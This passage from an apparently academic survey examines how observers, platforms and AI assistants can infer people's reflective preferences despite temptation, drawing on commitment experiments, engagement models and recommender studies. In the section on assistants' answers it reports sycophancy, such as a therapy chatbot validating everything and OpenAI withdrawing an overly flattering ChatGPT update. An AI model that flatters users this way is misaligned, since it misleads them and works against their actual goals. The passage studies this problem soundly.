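before β shrinks it. They will refuse even a free commitment if p is above one in seven, although their present bias is severe and they know about it.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos built a model of saving around the conflict between commitment and flexibility. As Stovall (2014) describes it in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, the person values both because they don't know how much they will need to spend or how strongly they will be tempted to spend more. An observer who offers only a choice between menus will find it hard to separate these motives, because commitment favors fewer options and flexibility favors more. If the two motives roughly cancel out, the person may look indifferent.

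Stovall's solution is to add an earlier stage where the person chooses between sets of menus, and so decides whether to keep the option of committing later. In his example, a dieter doesn't know whether steak or pasta is healthier, but a study due tomorrow morning will settle the question. The dieter expects to be tempted at the restaurant by whichever is less healthy. They don't want to commit to either dish today, but they want to be able to commit tomorrow, after reading the study and before reaching the restaurant.

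The same kind of offer would help with the exercise example. Suppose the chance of illness is 20% and the person knows by the evening before whether they are ill. A month ahead, a binding commitment is worth 2 − 2.8 = −0.8 to them, so they refuse it. The option of committing the evening before is worth 0.8 · 2 = 1.6. Someone who refuses the commitment and accepts the option reveals that they expect to be tempted and that they value flexibility.

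Stovall proves that, under his axioms, choices of this kind identify a person's possible reflective preferences and possible temptations almost uniquely. If the person's reflective preferences are certain, the choices also reveal how likely they think each temptation is. Ordinary menu choices don't reveal these probabilities. In one of his examples, the same ranking of menus fits both a person who expects to choose in a particular way half the time and one who expects to do so two-thirds of the time. But the method requires more complicated questions than ordinary menu comparisons, and it assumes that people are free of temptation when they decide whether to commit.

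### Why people accept commitments that they do not want

Some people accept commitments by mistake. Of the 54 people in Toussaert's experiment who preferred working without the story to having the choice, eight also said they preferred having to read it to choosing for themselves. This ranking was about as common as it would have been if everyone had answered at random, so some of the eight were probably careless. But a person who feels guilty about giving in might also answer this way, because reading the story is less shameful if there was no alternative.

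Answers were also inconsistent in other ways. Sixteen of the 120 participants ranked two menus equally and then offered to pay for one of them. Of the 43 people whose ranking suggested that they would resist temptation with effort, 18 wouldn't give up a cent or a minute to avoid the temptation. These refusals show how much the measured demand for commitment depends on which question is asked. They don't prove that the original rankings were mistakes, because a real preference may be worth less than a cent.

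Observers can detect some mistakes by offering the opposite commitment as well. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, nobody strictly prefers both {exercise} and {rest} to {exercise, rest}. The opposite offer should carry a small price, because a sophisticated person who expects to rest anyway loses nothing by committing to rest and might accept a free offer.

People may also accept a commitment because they think the experimenter wants them to. An offer of a gym contract may seem like a hint that they should exercise more. Laibson notes that almost all the evidence that people want pure commitments, meaning ones with no other benefit, comes from experiments with schemes designed by behavioural economists. Outside experiments, he finds only a few examples, including software that blocks websites, alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand, and Korean consumers who turn down free credit. We would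 expect this pattern if some participants were trying to please the experimenter, but it could also mean that firms gain little from selling commitments. Toussaert tried to reduce the problem by giving the menus neutral names and never putting the menu without the story at the top of the list.

Other choices look like commitments but have a different purpose. Someone who buys theatre tickets early has committed to going, but may have bought them only because the show was likely to sell out. Wertenbroch studied shoppers' tendency to buy sweets and other tempting goods in small packets, even though larger ones cost less per unit. Laibson points out that a naive person would do this too, because they expect to want only a single serving. An observer who treated the small packet as a commitment would wrongly conclude that this person is sophisticated.

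A similar problem arises with jobs and colleges. Employers set deadlines and require attendance, and some college instructors block the wireless network during classes. Few people seem to want these restrictions, and colleges don't advertise them. Laibson suggests that people join such institutions because earlier members did well there, without knowing that the restrictions were part of the reason. They benefit from a commitment they never asked for, and their decision to join is weak evidence of whether they expected to be tempted.

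### When the menu itself is tempting

Everything so far assumes that people feel no temptation when they choose a menu. Noor objects that a menu may itself be tempting, which can stop people from committing.

In his model, people who choose a menu for later feel part of the temptation now. They choose the menu A that maximises

U(A) + g · max t(y),

where U(A) is its value in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, max t(y) is the strongest temptation on it, and g is a number between 0 and 1. Each further period of delay multiplies the last term by g again. With g = 0.8, our dieter sees the menus like this:

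| When they choose | {salad} | {salad, fish} | {salad, burger} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free of temptation | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One period ahead | 4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Two periods ahead | 4 | 3.64 | 3.56 |

When choosing a restaurant one period ahead, the dieter avoids the one that serves fish, which would be a minor nuisance, but goes to the one that serves burgers, which will ruin the diet. The dieter no longer chooses commitment where it would help most. An observer who took these choices at face value would conclude that the dieter is tempted by fish but not by burgers.

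Noor gives the example of disulfiram for alcoholism and naltrexone for heroin and morphine addiction. These drugs have limited success, mainly because patients stop taking them even though they say they want the treatment. Noor suggests that patients are tempted to keep open the possibility of using again. They may also stop for other reasons, such as side effects, so this evidence is not conclusive.

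Noor's alternative is to use choices between sufficiently delayed options, so the observer doesn't need to find a moment when the person is completely free of temptation. He bases it on the finding that many people prefer $20 now to $30 in a month, but prefer the $30 if both payments are a month later. Gabaix and Laibson's forecasters are a problem for this method because they would also reverse their choices, though they simply see distant events less clearly.

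The model also suggests offering commitments that start later, because people who refuse a restriction that starts tonight may accept one that starts next month. In the table, the dieter refuses to rule out burgers one period ahead but agrees to do so two periods ahead. Noor cites experiments on saving as evidence that people want delayed commitments.

### What one answer is worth

A single answer to an offer of commitment is therefore weak evidence, and a refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance. Suppose 200 people all want, on reflection, to exercise, but only 100 of them will. The other 100 will give in and stay at home, and 40 of these are sophisticated and 60 are naive. Suppose also that 80% of the sophisticated people accept a free commitment to exercise, and that 20% of everyone else accepts it by mistake or to please whoever is asking.

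| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Give in, sophisticated | 32 | 8 |
| Give in, naive | 12 | 48 |
| Exercise anyway | 20 | 80 |
| Share who would give in | 69% | 41% |

Before asking whether each person wants a commitment, the observer thinks they have a 50% chance of giving in. If the person accepts, the estimate rises to 69%, and if they refuse, it falls only to 41%. A system that offered help only to people who asked for it would miss 56 of the 100 people who need it. These numbers are invented, but an observer will learn little from a refusal whenever many of the people who give in are naive.

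People who really want a commitment may be able to resist temptation without it. In Toussaert's experiment, the people who most clearly wanted to avoid the story were the least likely to read it. They wanted to be spared the effort of resisting. A system that treated their requests as predictions that they would give in would have been wrong about almost all of them, but it would still have been right to hide the story.

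What to observe next should depend on whether the person accepts the commitment. If they accept, charging a small price or making the opposite offer can help rule out carelessness. If they refuse and then stay at home, they may be naive, want flexibility, find the larger menu tempting, or just prefer to rest. The observer can separate a preference for rest from the other explanations by asking whether the person would rather have {exercise} or {rest} on some day well in the future. A naive person can answer this correctly because they don't have to predict what they would do if they had the choice. Naivete mainly limits what an observer can learn about t, how strongly rest will tempt the person. To learn that, the observer has to see what the person does when both options are available.

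## Ratings, explicit controls and other feedback on platforms and assistants

Online platforms rarely observe people choosing a menu. They record what people click, watch and read when tempting options are already on the screen, and usually recommend whatever they expect to increase that activity. To learn what people would want before being tempted, platforms have to infer more from these records or collect other kinds of feedback.

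### Longer sessions and unhappier users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could take this as a request for more, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl.

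As in Peysakhovich's model, each user has an impulsive System 1 and a reflective System 2. On a video app, the model works like this:

- While System 2 is interested, each video is worth v on average. After each video, System 2 stays interested with probability q.
- Each video takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere.
- Each video hooks System 1 with probability p, and the user then starts the next one without deciding to. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to stay.

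Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The user watches one video, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − q) videos that they wanted. They then stay until a video fails to hook them, which adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) videos that they didn't want. On average, therefore,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p).

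System 2 is sophisticated. It knows these averages and opens the app only if the utility is not negative.

Suppose q is 0.8 and W is 1. The table shows two apps that make their videos harder to stop watching. On the first, v stays at 2, while on the second the videos also get better, so v = 2 + 0.8p.

| p | Videos per session | Utility, first app | Utility, second app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
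| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | Nobody opens either app | 0 | 0 |

On the first app, sessions nearly double in length as p rises from 0 to 0.8, while their value to the user falls by four-fifths. The user quits once p passes 0.83. Sessions are longest just before that point, when a visit is worth nothing to the user. This could explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

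On the second app, users are best off when p is 0.5. Up to that point, longer sessions do mean happier users. It is impossible to tell from session lengths alone which column an app is in, or whether it has passed the best point.

Offering more choice can have a similar effect. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of hooking System 1, a page with five thumbnails has a 41% chance of doing so, and a page with ten has a 65% chance. More options also help System 2 find something good, so the best number for the user depends on both effects. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the number that maximises engagement is usually higher than the number that is best for the user, but they also constructed a case where it is lower.

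### Visits, surveys and breaks

Opening the app is a choice made before temptation, much like choosing a restaurant. Platforms can therefore learn something from who stays away.

Suppose users of the first app differ in how much their time is worth, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the share who open the app from 78% to 41%, but increases the number of videos each of them watches from six to nine. A test that looked only at people using the app would show that sessions had become 50% longer, even though total viewing fell from about 467 to 367 videos per 100 people, including those who didn't open the app.

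This evidence is weaker when people don't decide to visit. For example, a friend may send a video through another app, so that System 1 is already watching before System 2 can refuse. The model also doesn't include habits, which may bring people back to an app they would rather avoid.

Platforms can also ask people how they feel after a session. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether longer sessions leave people more satisfied, but a positive correlation doesn't show that System 1 is doing no harm. Suppose that p and q are both 0.8, v is 3 and W is 1. In a session of n videos, the user wanted (n + 1)/2 of them on average, so each extra video adds 3/2 − 1 = 0.5 to the session's value. Users are therefore happier after longer sessions, yet reducing p to 0.5 would raise the average value of a session from 6 to 9. Satisfaction that rises with session length and then falls is a clearer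 sign that the content is valuable but too moreish.

The platform can ask more directly how long people meant to stay. If they meant to watch five videos and watched nine, the four extra videos mean that p/(1 − p) = 4, so p is 0.8. Users of the second app are best off when they watch one unwanted video per session, because making the videos less gripping would also lower the videos' quality, so the platform should not try to reduce unwanted viewing to zero.

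Design changes can provide evidence without a survey. If an app inserts a break, people who are still interested will carry on and people who were only hooked will tend to leave, so many departures suggest a high p. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Both inferences assume that the designer knows how the feature affects System 1, which the data alone can't confirm.

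### When temptation is not the problem

Session length can also mislead when nobody is tempted. Suppose that p is 0 and W is 1. One excellent repair video worth 6 solves the user's problem, for a utility of 5. A series of four videos worth 2 each solves it more slowly, for a utility of 4. A platform that maximised viewing time would recommend the series. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, maximising engagement can fail users only by choosing content that is more moreish, or content that holds their interest for longer but is worth less per item.

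Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, describe another problem that doesn't involve temptation. In their model, a platform shows two items at a time, and the user takes the one they like better or leaves. Everyone likes popular items a little, but a few people love niche items and the rest dislike them. If niche fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by showing everyone two popular items forever, and never learns who would have loved the niche ones.

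The alternative is to start with one popular item and one niche item, then switch to popular items only for users whose choices suggest they don't care for niche ones. For a platform with a discount factor of 0.99, this reduced engagement by 0.12% and raised utility by 53%. The two measures differ so much because engagement only measures whether the user took something. With two popular items, users already took one about 84% of the time, and taking an item they loved counted no more than taking one they found acceptable.

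These users choose what they value most from what they are offered, so their choices are good evidence of their preferences. They need a wider selection, but a platform that assumed they were tempted might narrow it.

### Steering an algorithm by refusing

People who know that a platform tracks their behaviour may choose differently to influence what it shows them next. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies when this works for someone whose behaviour is partly impulsive.

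In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but also loves singer X, whose songs are distracting. The listener's System 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and System 1 decides how long to keep listening. The algorithm's objective is to maximise listening time, and it uses each acceptance or refusal to update its estimate of the listener's type.

Suppose singer X keeps people listening for ten songs and calm music keeps them listening for four. If the listener accepts singer X with probability f, recommending X leads to 10f songs on average, while recommending calm music leads to 4. The listener must therefore accept X less than 40% of the time for the algorithm to recommend calm music. If enough other people also refuse singer X while working, the algorithm will play calm music from the start. If most listeners want singer X, the algorithm will start with X, and anyone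 who wants calm music has to show it by refusing X.

Refusing means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Let a session with singer X be worth r to the listener and a session of calm music R, where R is larger. The listener discounts each further recommendation by γ. Accepting X every time is worth r/(1 − γ). Refusing once is worth nothing now and γR/(1 − γ) afterwards, because a single refusal is enough to show what kind of listener this is. Refusing is better if γ > r/R. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead the listener looks. The horizon must be longer than

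R/(R − r).

A listener who plans less far ahead accepts singer X every time, so the algorithm gets no evidence that they wanted something else. Present bias would make the first refusal even harder.

A small button that says "not interested" can help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. The listener can press it to reveal their type and still accept singer X up to 40% of the time, so they give up less. If pressing costs c, the horizon only needs to be longer than

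(R − 0.4r + c)/(R − r).

The table shows both thresholds when R is 10 and c is 0.2.

| Value of singer X (r) | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 12.8 |

Steering takes the most foresight when the two kinds of music are almost equally good. The listener then loses little from each bad recommendation, but the losses add up over a long period.

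The button works because listeners who press it also refuse singer X often enough to make X a poor recommendation for an algorithm that maximises listening time. The button doesn't change that objective, so if listeners pressed it and then accepted X every time, the algorithm would keep recommending X.

Shirali proves these results for two kinds of content. He assumes that users know what each kind is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Real listeners may not know how many refusals they need, or whether anything they do affects the algorithm.

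### Using one strong signal to interpret the others

A platform could instead treat such a button as evidence of what people value, and use it to interpret their other actions. Milli tried this on Twitter with notifications that recommended tweets. Users could open a notification, reply, retweet, mark the tweet as a favourite, or choose "See less often". Milli assumed that nobody chooses "See less often" for a notification they value.

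A simplified example shows how this one assumption helps to interpret other actions. Suppose that Twitter sends 1,000 notifications, that users value half of them, and that they choose "See less often" for 50. All 50 must be among the 500 that users didn't value, so users reject 10% of unwanted notifications. Suppose also that 100 notifications led to a favourite, and users chose "See less often" for one of them. If the same 10% rate applies, that one rejection implies about ten unwanted notifications, so users valued about 90 of the 100. Similarly, if users opened 300 notifications and rejected nine of them, about 90 were unwanted, so users valued about 70% of those they opened.

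Milli calls the rejection button an *anchor*. Her full method represents value as a hidden variable that is either 0 or 1, and uses a network of probabilities to describe how it affects each action and how the actions affect each other. It relies on three assumptions about the anchor:

- It carries information about value, whatever else the user did.
- It doesn't influence the user's other actions.
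- Once a user has chosen it, the other actions that made them more likely to choose it say nothing further about value.

The third assumption matters because people were more likely to choose "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they had seen enough by then to judge it. In the example, if users reject 20% of the unwanted notifications they open, nine rejections imply that only 45 of the 300 opened notifications were unwanted, so users valued 85% of those they opened.

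To correct for this, the platform needs to know how often people open notifications they value and notifications they don't. Milli estimated these rates by comparing notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. She assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people opened 5% of the first group and 20% of the second, for example, they would open 35% of the notifications they valued. Milli calls this a rough method. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to attract clicks, people might open more of the chosen notifications without valuing them more.

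She fitted three versions of the model to three days of data from millions of users. The first treats all actions as independent, given whether the user valued the notification. The second accounts for some actions requiring others, such as opening a tweet before replying to it, but ignores the effect of opening on the use of "See less often". The third includes that effect. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each action.

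| Action | Independent actions | Without the effect of opening | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Marked as favourite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stayed for more than 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Milli expected every action except opting out of notifications to raise the probability above its starting value of 0.5, and stronger actions, such as marking a favourite, to raise it more than a click. Only the full model met both expectations. This is only modest support for the model, because she added the effect of opening after seeing the second version fail to meet them.

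She describes other checks that a platform should make. It could ask users why they act as they do, since some people mark a tweet as a favourite only to save it or to end a conversation. It could also compare the estimates with surveys, and see whether more people complain or leave after it starts using the estimates. Her test on Twitter included none of these checks.

The model could still count temptation as value. Milli mentions addictive videos as one reason why engagement and value differ, but people choose "See less often" while the content is in front of them, when they may be least willing to reject it. Suppose users value 10 of 100 gossip posts, but are so absorbed that they reject just one of the other 90. The simple calculation again turns one rejection into ten unwanted posts, which implies that users valued 90 of the 100. Someone who can't stop reading may also stay for more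 than 20 seconds, which the full model treats as nearly certain proof of value. An anchor for tempting content would have to be just as reliable when people are hooked, or be collected at a calmer moment.

### Approval of an assistant's answers

Developers of AI assistants face a similar problem. Many train their systems on people's judgements of which answer is better, often using the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. Shirali points out that developers who do this are treating approval as a reliable guide to what people want.

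Users may be more likely to approve of answers that are pleasant to read. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by validating everything the user says, which may delay progress. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an assistant's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it overly flattering and agreeable.

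People may approve of flattery because they are tempted by it or because they mistakenly believe it. Suppose two people ask an assistant to review a business plan with a serious flaw, and both give it a high rating for praising the plan. The first knows about the flaw and had resolved to get honest criticism, but enjoys the praise. The second hasn't noticed the flaw and believes the praise.

Pointing out the flaw immediately might distinguish the two people, because the second would then have a reason to lower their rating, while the first would have learned nothing new. The same test separated Gabaix and Laibson's forecasters from people with present bias. Asking the two in advance would not distinguish them, because both would say they wanted an honest review.

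Developers could also collect ratings later, once people know how things turned out. This would help with the second person's mistake, and it might also help with the first person's temptation, because the pleasure of being praised will have faded. So if delayed ratings favour honest answers, developers can't tell from that alone which problem the delay solved. To find out, they could compare three groups: people who rate the answer immediately, people who are told the relevant facts and then rate it immediately, and people who rate it later.

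If people are mistaken, the assistant can give them better information and let them judge. But if they are tempted, it may need to follow their earlier instruction, such as "always tell me the worst problem first", even when they would rate a gentler answer higher.

### Describing preferences or showing them

Instructions also have weaknesses. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared what people write about their preferences with what they choose. They asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then to write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received only the person's choices, and another received only the prompt. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 similar problems. The agents' decisions could determine participants' bonuses, so participants had a reason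 to write helpful prompts.

| Information given to the agent | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices was small but statistically significant, and two well-chosen examples were enough to match the written prompt. This seems to be because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, while the AI-written prompts averaged 1,546 and did about as well as the choices. The advantage of choices was largest for people who often departed from the standard theory of choice under risk, perhaps because such preferences are harder to describe.

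Choices worked better for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, with no difference for the rest. Participants were also poor judges of which would work better for them. Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents. Of those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which was not significantly better than guessing.

This is good evidence against relying on a short written description, but it doesn't show that everyday behaviour is a better guide to what people want on reflection. Ellis and Huang scored each agent by how well it predicted later choices. By that measure, an agent that always ordered burgers for the dieter with cravings would be right 80% of the time, and one that followed the instruction "I want to eat salad" 20% of the time. The lottery experiment was not designed to tempt anyone, and Ellis and Huang leave present bias to future research.

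Their findings suggest a way to improve advance instructions. An assistant could show people a few pairs of meals for next week and ask them to choose one from each, instead of asking them to describe how they want to eat. People would then show their preferences by example, at a time when temptation is weak.

An assistant with both kinds of information also needs a rule for when they conflict. When the prompt and the choices led to different predictions, an agent given both followed the prompt's prediction 67% of the time when it ran on Claude and 49% of the time on GPT-5.4. Two assistants could therefore treat the same person's lapses quite differently, even if no one had decided how they should treat them.

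### Limits that people set for themselves

Some software lets people restrict their own options, so platforms can observe something close to a menu choice. Phones can lock an app after half an hour, and browser extensions can hide a news feed. It is hard to choose how strict a limit should be, because people easily dismiss a weak one but may find a strict one so frustrating that they abandon it.

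Strict limits can also block things people want. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) surveyed 606 American YouTube users. About half were trying to change how they used YouTube or planned to within a month. About a third of the goals people gave were to watch less. About half were to watch different things, such as more educational videos and less comedy, and blocking YouTube would serve many of these goals badly.

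Researchers built an app for watching YouTube videos with a Focus Mode, which opens on a search box, and an Explore Mode, which opens on recommendations. For three weeks, 46 people who wanted to change their viewing used the app, spending one week with each mode and one with a version that let them switch between the two. The switchable version generally gave them more sense of control, more satisfaction and a better match with their goals. It let them search for something specific first and explore from there, rather than face a page of recommendations immediately. The tool was still useful even though participants could have given in and switched to recommendations at once. But the sample was small, the participants already wanted to change, and a week is a short time to test a commitment.

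*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that reminds people of their plans without blocking anything. The user types an intention, such as "study", and the assistant asks up to two questions to make it more specific. A language model then checks the screen every two seconds and sends a notification if the activity doesn't seem to match the intention, so the assistant can treat a lecture on YouTube differently from a music video. Users can tell the assistant when it is wrong.

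Over three weeks, 22 people tried this assistant, as well as a simple reminder and a program that only recorded their activity. They spent an estimated 10% of their time off task with the assistant and 17% with the reminder. They also rated their activity as closer to their intentions with the assistant (4.44) than with the reminder (4.23). The off-task estimates need some caution because a language model also produced them. In a separate test, the assistant detected distraction with 88% accuracy, but Choi and colleagues created the distracted examples by pairing recordings of one task with the stated intention for another. Real distractions may be harder to recognise, since people often drift from a task gradually.

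Both tools record what people planned and what they did afterwards, but the records need interpreting:

| What the software records | It may mean that the person | But they may also |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses Focus Mode before starting | Expects recommendations to tempt them | Find the search page more convenient |
| Switches to Explore Mode soon afterwards | Gave in | Have found what they were looking for |
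| Dismisses a reminder and carries on | Is too absorbed to stop | Have changed their plan for a good reason |
| Replaces a strict limit with a weaker one | Is tempted by the larger menu | Have found that the limit blocked useful things |

Lukoff and colleagues describe an earlier tool, HabitLab, whose users tended to start with difficult restrictions and gradually move to easier ones, while still hoping to return to the difficult ones. A system that recorded only their current settings would infer that they no longer wanted much restraint.

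Timing could help separate the explanations. The software could ask in the evening which mode the person wants the next morning, then let them change it in the morning. Someone who keeps choosing Focus Mode for the next day and keeps leaving it within minutes is probably giving in. If they also start choosing Explore Mode for the next day, they have probably changed their mind. The evening question should not affect what the person can watch that night, because the larger menu might then tempt them as they answer.

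A platform can also learn about its content from how people use its settings. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people add breaks to their feeds as the platform changes its recommendations. If sessions get longer and more people ask for breaks, the platform is probably increasing engagement at its users' expense. This works only if the break setting stays equally easy to find, because hiding it would reduce requests no matter how tempted users were.

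The strictness of a control also affects what a platform can learn from it. A blocker with no override shows what people planned, but not what they would have done without it. A limit that people can lift with some effort gives evidence of both, though it protects them less.

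## Whether the reflective preference is the right target

A limit that people cannot lift holds them to their earlier plans, while one that they can lift lets them do what they want at the time. A designer who has to choose between the two must decide which preference should count. Most work on temptation favours the earlier one. The reasoning behind this has three premises:

1. People have a stable ranking of their options when they are not tempted.
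2. The choices they make in advance express this ranking.
3. The ranking has authority over what they want in the moment.

If all three are true, a system should learn the reflective ranking, which commitment utility represents, and serve it.

### The case for siding with the plan

People who give in to temptation often still think their original plan was better. The smoker in Evans and colleagues' example wants to quit, regrets smoking, and would probably not regret a day without cigarettes. When the smoker lights a cigarette, they have learned nothing new that could justify the change of mind.

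Even at the moment of temptation, people may want to keep to the plan on all the other days. The person in the exercise example stays at home because going today is worth −2 to them, but they value each later session at +1. If they had to choose, just before the first session, between exercising every day this week and not exercising at all, they would choose to exercise, because the week would be worth −2 + 6 · 1 = +4. A system that gets them to the gym all week is therefore doing something they accept both in advance and on the first day.

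A system also can't avoid the question by following orders, because an agent that always obeys the latest instruction sides with whichever self gave it. In the working paper *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage describes a finance chief who approves seventeen of an AI agent's recommendations after midnight. The approvals may reflect the priorities the chief set for the quarter, or just a wish to empty the queue and go to bed.

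### Preferences that form as people choose

The claim that people have a stable ranking is easiest to test where nothing tempts them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 questions over up to two weeks. Six questions came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

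On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question about 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the details were more evenly balanced. The Boltzmann formula would predict this, since under it choices are least consistent when two options are nearly equal.

Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models differed more when the sessions were further apart. If random errors were the only cause and were equally common in every session, the time between sessions would make no difference, so some people's views were probably changing too. Some participants also came to rely on fewer details, either because they had settled on what mattered or because they were tired of the task.

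This distinction matters because an observer should average out errors but follow a real change of view. Still, most answers stayed the same, so the study suggests that reflective preferences are less stable than the argument assumes, not that they don't exist.

Choosing can change what people prefer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people come to value an option more after taking it and less after rejecting it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The wording of a question can also affect preferences. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same. Asking someone to compare two menus may therefore create part of the preference that the observer records.

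Behavioural economists often try to work out what a person would have chosen with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make the more basic objection that this treats the person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, without explaining how the inner agent reaches its preferences.

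"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" uses the example of Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. It compares him with an imaginary "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle how to weigh health against enjoyment. If they don't, he makes no mistake in reasoning when he takes whichever dish attracts him, and which one attracts him still depends on the display. In that case, removing Joe's limitations would not reveal a hidden preference for cake or fruit.

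Unlike Joe, who has never asked anyone to move the cake, the dieter avoids restaurants that serve burgers. This is evidence that the dieter has a view about burgers that doesn't depend on how they are displayed. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two systems in conflict may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, but they are more sceptical of using it to explain every inconsistent choice.

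In another reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) argues that we can make sense of purifying preferences without assuming an inner agent if we appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. But if two attitudes conflict, the requirement that they fit together doesn't determine which one to give up.

Infante and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with the statistician Leonard Savage, who noticed that his choices between two pairs of gambles violated his own axioms. He redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, reconsidered his preferences, and reversed one of his choices. He had found a consistent view he could accept, but Infante and colleagues see no reason to think it was the only correct one.

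They suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. A researcher mapping unemployment may have to assign one home to people who have two or none, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. Similarly, an observer could use a fitted c to summarise someone's advance choices without claiming that c already existed in the person's head. Such a summary would be enough for many practical purposes, but treating c this way weakens the case for overruling the person on the basis of c.

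### What calm planning leaves out

Advance choices also depend on how people feel when they make them. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack. The week's delay did not remove the effect of being hungry while choosing.

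Infante and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which snack was the more rational choice. If the snack was due to arrive in the late afternoon, the hungry workers may have made the better forecast, because they already felt the hunger they would feel then. The same doubt applies to the early lunch orders in Schelling's corporate dining room, because staff who had just eaten breakfast may have underestimated how much lunch they would need.

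Pain is a harder case. Suppose a woman expecting her first child tells her midwife to refuse her pain relief, whatever she says later. In labour, she asks for it. Her instruction resembles the traveller's request for a room without a television, since she foresaw a later preference and asked someone to frustrate it. But she had never felt labour pain. If she expected it to reduce her utility by 4 units and valued a birth without drugs at 6, the plan seemed to be worth 2 to her. If the pain actually reduces her utility by 9, the plan is worth −3, even though she has no present bias. Treating her request as a lapse would mean trusting her earlier forecast over what she now knows about the pain.

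A woman may plan to give birth without pain relief. Her midwife could ask her again after the birth whether she wanted it, but by then she may remember the pain as milder than it was. Her plan would be better evidence of what she prefers if she had already given birth without pain relief and knew what she was refusing.

Calm planning can also undervalue pleasure. Suppose a man plans his week every Sunday and always follows the plan. He never has dessert or stays out late with friends, because neither seems worth much when he is planning. An observer would find no lapses to correct, but the man may be missing a lot that he would enjoy.

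Stuart Armstrong's *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017) describes how a system could make this worse. Like Peysakhovich, he models a person who discounts short-term pleasures faster than long-term rewards. A system could make this person consistent by freezing their current objective and pursuing it from then on. With the discount factors from Peysakhovich's example, 0.6 and 0.99 per day, the weight of pleasure relative to long-term rewards would fall to 8% after five days and 0.7% after ten, so the system would soon ignore pleasure almost completely. Giving both the same discount factor has the opposite problem, because pleasure would count for far more in long-term plans than before.

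Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, replied that freezing is correct by definition, because a person designing an agent to act for them would want it to pursue their current goals. But if they designed the agent ten days later, they would give full weight to that day's pleasures. Kosoy's argument shows what the person would choose on each day, but not why the first day's choice should bind them on later days.

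Armstrong's remaining option depends on how people see themselves. They may regard a pleasure as a sin to eliminate, an indulgence to reduce a little, or a quirk to keep. A system could find out which view the man holds by asking him how many evenings a month should include dessert. He might say four, even if he would say no to dessert on any particular evening.

### Which self to side with

Even if advance choices express a stable and well-informed preference, we still need a reason to give it priority. Neither of Schelling's two selves is an impartial judge of the other. The self who makes the plan can consider the whole week at once, but the self who carries it out endures the discomfort. The week of exercise gives both selves something they want, because the tempted self gains from the later sessions. The woman in labour has no such later occasions to compensate her for the pain.

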